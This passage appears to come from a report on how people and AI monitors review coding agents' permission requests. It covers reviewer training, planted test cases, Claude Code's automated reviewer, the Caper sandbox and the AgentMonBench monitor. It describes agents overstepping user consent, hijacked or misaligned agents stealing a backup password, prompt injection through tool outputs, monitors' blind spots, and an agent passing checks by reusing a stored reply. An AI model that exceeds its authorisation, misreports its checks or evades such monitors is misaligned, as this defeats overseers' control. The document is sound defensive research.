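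The kind of alternative reviewers are asked for matters as well as the number. Asking the administrator what else the password could be used for is more likely to make them think of theft than asking why else the agent might want the file, which may only produce another version of the repair explanation. If they can't think of anything, the company would do better to supply an example than to have them keep searching. It could also tell reviewers that most people find this difficult because they have seen few attacks. That would apply the finding about people who blamed their own lack of knowledge, though nobody in those experiments was reviewing an agent's requests.

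### Quick decisions, many times over

Reviewers have much less time at a permission prompt than participants had in most of these experiments. People in the firefighter study wrote out their explanations, and the intelligence analysts needed a morning or an afternoon for one problem. Nobody could draw up a table of competing explanations at every prompt. Even naming one alternative, at ten seconds per prompt, would add about eight minutes to a session of 50 prompts. A reviewer could reasonably save the exercise for requests that show one of the warning signs, such as an action that cannot be undone or data that leaves the company.

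The instruction to look for security flaws is easier to fit into a prompt, because people could read it in moments and apply it as they worked. But Braz and colleagues gave it only once, just before a single review. If it appeared on every prompt, it could become as easy to ignore as the prompt itself, since Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session. A single warning at the start may not work either, because most participants in Li and colleagues' study did not notice theirs.

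Training avoids this problem because it adds nothing to the prompt. The students in Paris applied what they had learned days later, to a problem that looked nothing like the game. But they made one unfamiliar decision in a class where their job was to analyse it. A reviewer who has approved 40 similar requests that morning may not treat the next one as a problem to analyse, even after good training.

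A reviewer could also consider alternative explanations before the requests begin. Hirt and Markman mention an experiment by Anderson (1982) in which people explained both possible outcomes before they saw any evidence, and this too reduced bias. Before starting the agent, the administrator could spend a minute thinking about what software with access to the backup server could do besides repair it. One obvious possibility is copying the backups to an outside server. When the password request arrived, the administrator would already have theft in mind as a possible purpose, and might need only a few seconds to compare it with the repair. Anderson's participants judged only one set of evidence, so it is unclear whether the preparation would still help at the fiftieth prompt.

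## Practising on planted cases and measuring the result

In ordinary work, a reviewer seldom finds out whether an approval was a mistake. If the administrator approves the password request and nothing bad happens, the agent may have been repairing the backups, or it may have kept the password for later. When a company writes a practice case, it knows the right answer and can tell the reviewer immediately after the decision.

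### An exercise for reviewers

The following exercise is a proposal based on the experiments on reviewers and on alternative explanations, and nobody has tested it. For each practice case, the reviewer would:

1. read the stated task and the proposed action
2. name one alternative plan, or two at most, and say what the agent would do next under each
3. choose a discriminating check
4. approve the action, refuse it or offer the agent a narrower one
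5. learn what the agent was doing, and whether the check could have revealed it.

In the backup case, the administrator might identify the alternative plan as copying the backups to an outside server. The third step is harder because several natural checks would give the same result under both plans.

| Possible check | If the agent is repairing the backups | If the agent is stealing them |
|---|---|---|
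| Ask the agent why it wants the file | It wants to test the login | It gives the same reason |
| Confirm that the command only reads the file | It does | It does |
| Look in the log for a login error | There probably is one | There may or may not be one |
| Offer the password's expiry date instead | The date may be all it needs | The date is no use for copying the backups |

The last check is whether the diagnosis needs the password itself or only its expiry date. If the password expired yesterday, the administrator has found the fault without showing the agent the password. If it hasn't expired, the agent may have a good reason to test the login. An agent that insists on the password isn't necessarily trying to steal it, since agents making honest repairs also ask for more than they need. An agent that is trying to steal a password could accept the date and look for one elsewhere, but the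 administrator would at least have kept this one from it.

The same password request should appear in several versions. In one, the log shows that the storage service rejected the login, and the agent is making a repair. In another, the log shows that the disk is full, so the repair doesn't need the password, and the agent would next copy the backups out. Reviewers can't get both versions right by always approving or always refusing password requests. A third version could combine a real login error with an agent that would steal the backups. Reviewers couldn't detect this from the log, so the best response would be to offer narrower access than the password gives.

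The company should score a reviewer's checks as well as the decision, because a reviewer can refuse a harmful request by luck. The score should depend on which checks the reviewer chose, since people in the study of hidden programming defects nearly always made an extra check but often chose an uninformative one.

### Why people miss rare targets

Practice cases would contain far more harmful requests than real work does, and people tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search pictures somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers suggested that people who keep finding nothing give up each search sooner.

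Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff offered a different explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among other objects, and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. When only 2% of the pictures contained a tool, people without this key missed 31% of the tools, and people with it missed 10%. Many of the misses were therefore slips, in which people had noticed the tool but had already pressed the key for "absent". A reviewer who clicks "approve" too fast could make the same slip, and the agent may have run the command before the reviewer can reverse the approval.

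Slips do not explain every miss. Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that letting people correct their answers did not remove the effect in harder searches. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The shift was large, though smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which may mean that weak results went unpublished. The shift was also larger when people were told after every answer whether they were right, presumably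 because most of this feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. A company should therefore be wary of telling reviewers, after each routine approval, that the action was harmless.

Some of this caution about reporting a target is sensible because harm is rare, but a reviewer may not have taken into account how serious the harm would be.

Searching a picture also differs from judging a request, because the path in a permission prompt is in plain view. Checking identity documents is more similar, because the screener can see both the photograph and the face and has to decide whether they match. *When experience does not promote expertise* found that security professionals also missed fake documents when fakes were rare, and that telling people whether each answer was right did not help.

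### Adding targets to find

Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. In Chen and Howe's account, people searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, and at intervals they did ten blocks of 40 images, half of which contained one. They then missed rare targets no more often than common ones. But the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials.

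Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread the extra targets through the work instead. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, and a T was present in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. The researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a T, which the computer circled after the student had answered. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays when the extra displays were included, and they hardly ever reported a T that wasn't there. In a later experiment with two targets, extra displays raised the share of targets found in ordinary displays from 69% to 74%.

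The benefit did not spread to other targets. When students had to look for both Ts and Os but the extra displays all contained the same target letter, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at items that resembled the letter they had been seeing most but did not inspect more of the display, which may explain the result.

A company that planted only password thefts might therefore train reviewers to notice only password thefts. Rare kinds of harm are a particular worry. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

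### False threats at airports

Many airports already plant targets in real work through threat image projection, in which a computer adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots the threat learns at once that it wasn't real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that the system gives screeners more threats to find and lets the airport measure how many they miss. At the European airport they studied, screeners detected 88% of the false threats. At many airports, EU rules require screeners whose performance falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

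It is harder to say how much the system helps screeners find real weapons. Becker and colleagues cite research showing that detection improved at airports that had adopted it, compared with airports that had not, but note that the system's performance data are classified. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 2016 that American airports had not sent all their results to the national database, which limited what the government could learn from them for training.

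The false threats also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them, and 34% looked artificial or showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags. Screeners who learn to recognise such images may look for signs of a fake instead of for weapons.

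Companies could plant permission prompts in much the same way, as Anthropic did in its experiment with paid testers. But reviewers would recognise a planted command as easily as the gun on the purse if it had nothing to do with the agent's last few steps. Commands that follow naturally from the agent's work are harder to write, but they are the ones that would test the stated-task presumption.

### What simulated phishing has taught companies

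Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to get people to reveal passwords or install harmful software. Many companies send their staff simulated phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link sees a page of advice. This resembles the proposed exercise in that people make a decision during their normal work and then learn the answer, but the results have been disappointing.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Training that appeared after a click did not make them more resistant to phishing, and could make them more susceptible.

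*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial since then, which covered eight months of simulated phishing sent to 19,789 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation. The organisation had randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page if they clicked. Averaged over the ten emails, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's.

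The choice of email affected the click rate far more than the training did. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. Without a control group, a company that sent the holiday email in January and the password email in June could have credited its training for the drop in clicks.

Ho and colleagues found two reasons why the training achieved so little. First, only employees who clicked received it, and about 10% clicked in a typical month, although 56% clicked at least once over the eight months. Second, those who received the training mostly ignored it. More than half of sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them.

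People who completed an interactive lesson with questions had 19% lower odds of a later failure than people who were given one and didn't finish. The lesson may have worked, or more careful people may be more likely to finish lessons. Completing a static page of advice was not associated with lower odds, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

The proposed exercise avoids some of these problems because every reviewer would do it, including those who decide correctly, and they would have to answer questions instead of reading a page. But a company would need to set aside working time for it. If the lesson appeared after a mistake, while the administrator was trying to get the backups running, they would probably close it as quickly as the healthcare staff did.

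### Better judgment or greater suspicion

A phishing trial that counts only clicks cannot show whether staff have learned to recognise phishing or have become reluctant to open any link. The same problem would arise if a company counted only the harmful requests its reviewers stopped. It also needs the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless requests that reviewers reject. The share of harmful requests they stop is called the hit rate. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, combines the two in a measure of sensitivity:

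sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here, z converts a percentage into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer who stops harmful and harmless requests at the same rate has a sensitivity of zero, however many harmful ones they stop.

Suppose that before training, reviewers stop 14% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones (these figures are invented). The table compares three possible results of the training, all with the same hit rate.

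| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14% | 3% | −1.08 − (−1.88) | 0.80 |
| After: judgment slightly worse | 40% | 17% | −0.25 − (−0.95) | 0.70 |
| After: judgment unchanged | 40% | 14.6% | −0.25 − (−1.05) | 0.80 |
| After: judgment much better | 40% | 3% | −0.25 − (−1.88) | 1.63 |

In the second row, reviewers catch nearly three times as many harmful requests as before, mainly because they refuse more readily. They are slightly worse than before at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

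Greater suspicion may still be worthwhile when missing a harmful request would be very damaging. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and each wrongful rejection costs $50, the change from the first row to the second costs about $27,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. A company that wants only greater suspicion could probably get it more cheaply by telling reviewers to refuse more often.

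Research on planted targets has raised the same question. In the experiment with bursts of luggage images, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same. In two later studies, of professional baggage screeners and of specialists who check cell samples for cervical cancer, bursts also improved sensitivity. Chen and Howe then used volunteers and artificial images to test a breast screening scheme in which one person checks each image, with many planted targets mixed in, instead of two people checking it without any. Hits and false alarms both rose in the more realistic of their two experiments, and they decided not to recommend a clinical trial. Becker and colleagues saw no increase in false alarms, but their students made so few that the researchers could not calculate sensitivity in the usual way.

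The measure also applies to people reviewing agents. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a fuller prompt raised the hit rate from 45% to 67.5% and the false alarm rate from 8.3% to 12.5%. Sensitivity therefore rose from about 1.26 to 1.60, so the extra information seems to have improved people's judgment as well as making them more cautious. These figures are approximate because they pool all the volunteers' answers.

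### What a sound trial would need

A test of the exercise would need harmful actions that fit the task and harmless ones that look odd. Otherwise, a reviewer could score well by refusing anything unusual.

| | Looks like part of the repair | Looks odd |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Reading the error log | Opening the staff holiday calendar, because the backup script skips company holidays |
| Harmful | Reading the storage password in order to copy the backups | Sending the password to an unfamiliar server |

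If the planted cases are split equally among harmful actions that look odd, harmful actions that look ordinary, harmless actions that look odd and harmless actions that look ordinary, a reviewer who refuses whatever looks odd will stop half of the harmful actions and half of the harmless ones. That reviewer's sensitivity, meaning the ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones, is zero. Each harmful case also needs some evidence that a reviewer could find, such as a log that shows a full disk, because otherwise the case measures only how readily people refuse.

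The researchers should randomly assign reviewers to three groups and give every group the same test. One group would do the exercise, one would do nothing, and one would get only a short reminder that some requests are harmful. The reminder group is needed because Ho and colleagues describe a later study by Lain and colleagues in which phishing training worked no better than emails warning staff about the consequences of failing again. If the reminder worked as well as the exercise, the company could skip the exercise.

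The test should come weeks or months after the training. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people's scores on security quizzes had returned to their original level after four or five months, and one in which the gain was gone after a month. The test should also include kinds of harm that weren't in the practice cases, such as deleting shared files if those cases were all about passwords.

Harmful requests should be rare in the test, as they are at work, but this means the trial needs more reviewers. If each reviewer sees only one harmful request, the trial would need about 45 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 14% to 40%. Detecting a rise from 14% to 20% would take about 600 per group. The false alarm rate is easier to measure, since each person sees many harmless requests.

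Finally, the researchers should record how long reviewers spend on each request and how many harmless requests they reject. If trained reviewers catch more planted cases only because they spend an extra minute on each request, they may stop taking that time when they are busy.

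## Changing what the reviewer is shown and asked

Besides training reviewers, a company can change the review itself in ways that don't depend on people becoming more suspicious. It can let a second AI model answer routine requests, have a person approve a plan before work begins, or add facts and competing explanations to what the reviewer sees.

### What Claude Code's automated reviewer reads

Claude Code's automated reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's prose, including the short description attached to a command, or tool outputs such as files and web pages. Anthropic says withholding tool outputs is the reviewer's main protection against prompt injection, because an attacker's instructions usually arrive in them. A separate scanner checks tool outputs before the agent reads them and attaches a warning if something looks like an attempt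 to redirect the agent.

According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the automated reviewer also reads the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that the agent loads. A rule such as "never force push" therefore reaches both, but anyone who can edit the file can also influence both.

The automated reviewer sees no tool outputs, so it can't check the agent's facts, a limitation Anthropic accepts. The administrator can look in the backup log for a login error, but the automated reviewer can't, because the log's contents are a tool output. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent got the job's number from a query or made it up.

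### The stated task as evidence and as a source of error

Anthropic compared this design with two alternatives:

| What the automated reviewer read | Result |
|---|---|
| User's messages, commands, agent's prose and tool outputs | Worse at detecting overeager actions |
| User's messages and commands | The version Anthropic chose |
| Commands only | Fewest misses, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for |

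Anthropic thinks the fullest version did worse because a short transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. Anthropic added the prose and the outputs at the same time, so the comparison does not show which of them worsened the result.

The commands-only version shows why a reviewer needs the stated task. A command that deletes branches from a shared server looks the same whether the user asked for it or the agent overstepped, and only the user's messages can show which happened. But this version also missed the fewest dangerous actions, so reading the user's messages apparently led the reviewer to approve some actions it would otherwise have blocked. That fits Anthropic's finding that most of the misses it examined came from misjudging the user's consent. Human reviewers who rely on the stated-task presumption make a related mistake, because they also start from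 a real request and interpret it too broadly to cover the action under review.

Another possible explanation is that a reviewer refuses more often overall when it doesn't know what the user asked for, and Anthropic gives no false alarm rates for the comparison.

Anthropic tried to correct the consent errors by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but as of March 2026 it had found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Under its configuration guide, a user's message overrides an ordinary blocking rule only if it directly and specifically describes the action. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. A company could give its human reviewers the same test by asking them which of the user's words name the proposed action.

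### How often the automated reviewer is wrong

The automated reviewer works in two stages. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, a second stage reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions allowed (52 real actions) | Data leaks allowed (1,000 artificial attempts) |
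|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. It also makes the reviewer better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones, not just more lenient. On the sensitivity measure used for training trials, the first stage alone scores about 2.9 on real actions, and the two stages together score about 3.6.

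The 17% is uncertain because it represents about nine misses out of 52 actions, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also collected only actions that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged, so the sample excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. The automated reviewer might also find those harder to catch.

Later tests used different material, records of real coding sessions in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had planted artificial attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. Its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. More information can evidently help an automated reviewer when it comes from somewhere other than the agent's own account.

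Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the reviewer helps, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without it. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that automated review helps. Attacks on that model succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with Codex's automated reviewer.

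*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable results. The study gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. For example, a user might ask it to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when the list also held similarly named jobs belonging to other people. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and auto mode allowed 81% of the unauthorised ones.

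Part of the reason is that edits to files inside the project skip the automated reviewer, on the assumption that users can inspect and undo them through version control. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the project file that listed them, which had the same effect. But the reviewer also did badly on the 160 actions it checked. It blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions and 32% of the authorised ones, so overall it could not tell them apart. It did better on some tasks, such as job cancellations, where auto mode stopped 47% of the unauthorised ones and 11% of the authorised ones.

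Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figures with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their requests to be hard and ran the test before Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. Their results still show what automated review leaves to people. If a request doesn't specify which jobs or branches the user means, no reviewer can reliably work it out from the request alone, so the user has to clarify.

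### Showing what a command does

Some commands would mislead any reviewer who reads only their text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a standard command that deletes old build files and recompiles a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project. In one project it removes only the build files, while in another it also removes the source code and its history.

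The Caper system runs each command in an isolated container before anyone approves it. It records which files the command changes, which protected files it reads and which outside connections it attempts. A separate AI reviewer gets a short report of these effects. If the reviewer refuses the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-sounding command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

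| What the AI reviewer saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Command and conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Command, conversation and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Command, conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Reading the conversation made the reviewer more cautious about both dangerous commands and their safe counterparts. Showing it a command's predicted effects prevented slightly more harm than showing it the observed effects, but with predictions it still blocked most of the safe commands. It could tell the dangerous commands from the safe ones only when it saw their observed effects.

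In the last row, as in Anthropic's comparison, the reviewer missed least when it wasn't shown the user's request. Withholding the request had no downside here because the harm was always to a file that the request hadn't mentioned. The reviewer never had to decide whether the user wanted something deleted, as it would with a request like "clean up old branches".

Wu and colleagues also ran Claude Code's auto mode on the 102 dangerous tasks, and 62.7% ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without review. They used other companies' models as both agent and reviewer, so this tests auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic sells. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the harm rate was 19.7% without review, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper.

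A trial run would help the administrator if a script described as a login test also tried to send the password to an unfamiliar server, but it would not show why the agent is trying to read the password file. Caper also has to keep the network off during the trial, because data that has left the container can't be recalled. An attacker could also write a tool that behaves well until the trial is over. Someone still has to decide whether the effects fall within the user's request. Wu and colleagues gave that job to an AI model, so they did not test whether people would use a report of the effects well. Even with fuller information, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved about a third of harmful requests.

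### Agreeing on a plan first

A plan lets the user settle questions before the agent acts on its own answers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, describes joint planning as a way to establish common ground. Agents that work entirely on their own often fill gaps in their instructions wrongly. For example, if an agent plans to clean up old branches by deleting them from the shared server, a user who meant only local copies can correct the plan before anything is deleted.

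*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four oversight strategies with 48 people on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent, and in how closely the person was involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but when such an action did appear, these strategies did not improve people's success at stopping it to the same degree. Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure.

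The plan therefore seems to have helped mostly before the agent started work. This makes it useful against overeager actions and honest mistakes, which often begin with a gap in the instructions. It protects less against a hijacked agent, which may read the attacker's instructions after the user has approved the plan, or a misaligned agent, which can leave a step out of the plan.

Chen and colleagues found that whether people intervened depended partly on whether a risky moment was recognisable as needing their judgment. A high-level plan doesn't make such moments recognisable, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a user who approves one cannot catch an error in a command's details. An approved plan could even strengthen the stated-task presumption, because an action that matches one of its steps may look as though the user has already agreed to it. Chen and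 colleagues' results don't show whether this happened.

A more specific plan might help with later prompts. Suppose the backup plan includes the step "find out when the password last changed, without opening the password file". If the agent then asks to open the file, the administrator can see that it has departed from the plan without having to suspect theft. With the vaguer step "check the password", the same request would look routine. If the plan lists what the agent will leave alone, the reviewer can check each request against that list, though somebody has to know enough about the job to write it.

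### Putting competing explanations on the screen

The administrator approved the password request because only one purpose came to mind, and software could suggest others. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a similar kind of decision aid, called "evaluative AI". Many decision aids recommend one answer and may then explain it, but this one need not recommend anything. It can rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, and the person chooses which to examine. The tool then gives the evidence for and against each one, or the evidence that favours one over another.

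A permission prompt built this way might look like this:

| Possible purpose of the password request | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the backup login | The log shows a login error | The agent could check the expiry date without the password |
| Copying the backups elsewhere | An earlier command contacted an unfamiliar server | The agent has not tried to transfer any files |

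Nobody appears to have tested such a prompt, and the two available tests of Miller's idea disagree. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), members of the public used a decision aid based on housing data. Those who saw evidence for several hypotheses made better decisions than those who got either a recommendation or an explanation without one. Compared with people who got a recommendation, they also relied less on the AI when it was wrong, and they took about as long. The study measured decision quality with a Brier score, which is based on how far a person's stated probabilities are from what turns out to be true. That measure suits the reviewer's problem because a good reviewer also has to know how unsure to be.

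In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), the approach did not improve decisions, and participants engaged only superficially with the evidence for and against. Similarly, an administrator approving a fiftieth request could easily glance at the table without reading it.

Permission prompts raise two further problems. First, if the agent under review wrote the list of possible purposes, a hijacked or misaligned agent could offer two harmless ones and leave out the real one, so separate software would have to write the list. That software could still omit the right purpose. Second, theft is very rare, and a prompt that always shows it beside repair might make the two seem about equally likely. Reviewers would then refuse too many harmless requests. The tool could state how rare theft is, or show alternatives only when a request has one of the warning signs, such as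 data leaving the company. Either way, the administrator still has to weigh the evidence and decide whether to look for more.

### Pointing out choices the agent did not mention

Permission prompts cover an agent's actions, but the agent also makes choices that never appear in a prompt. For instance, it may drop incomplete records from an analysis and report only the result, so the user doesn't know there was a choice to question. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether AI monitors can find such choices and point to the evidence for them.

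The benchmark has three parts, each with 100 examples from software engineering. For one part, the researchers deleted requirements from a task description, and the monitor had to notice what the code did that the description no longer specified. For another, they changed the code so that it contradicted the description but still passed its tests. The third part uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor saw only what came before the objection and had to identify the choice the user objected to.

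| What the monitor had to find | Average score with the original material | Average score with organised evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that the description left open | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Behaviour that contradicted the description | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| The choice a user later objected to | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The scores run from 0 to 1 and are averages over eight AI models. Each row uses a different measure, so scores can be compared only within a row. For the second column, the researchers' software sorted the material into separate activities and linked each one to its source. In the user sessions, it grouped the user's requests with the agent's actions and replies. This sorting helped most models, but even the best scored only 0.52 on the choices that users later objected to.

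Correct evidence was harder to find in longer records. Three of the models, working from the original user sessions, pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest records and 42% of the longest. People are likely to need the most help with the longest records.

Sun and colleagues also added their monitor to Codex and tried it on five research tasks adapted from real problems. In one, Codex's checks of an online service passed only because it had reused a stored reply. With the monitor, Codex told the user that the live connection was untested. In another, the plan named two goals without ranking them, so Codex asked, and the user chose accuracy. Without the monitor, Codex disclosed none of the five problems. Because these demonstrations used tasks with a known problem, they do not show how often the monitor would raise pointless questions in ordinary work.

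A monitor of this kind could alert the administrator that the agent had logged in with a colleague's password, even if no prompt had mentioned it. The administrator would still have to decide whether that was acceptable, and the alert would not guarantee a better decision. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, people did not catch more wrong answers when they could see a list of the agent's assumptions. However, that list came from the agent's own record, and a separate monitor might be more reliable.

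AgentMonBench also focuses on choices that someone could recognise as questionable from the available evidence. If an agent reads the password file for a repair and keeps the password for later, it makes no visible choice that a monitor could report.
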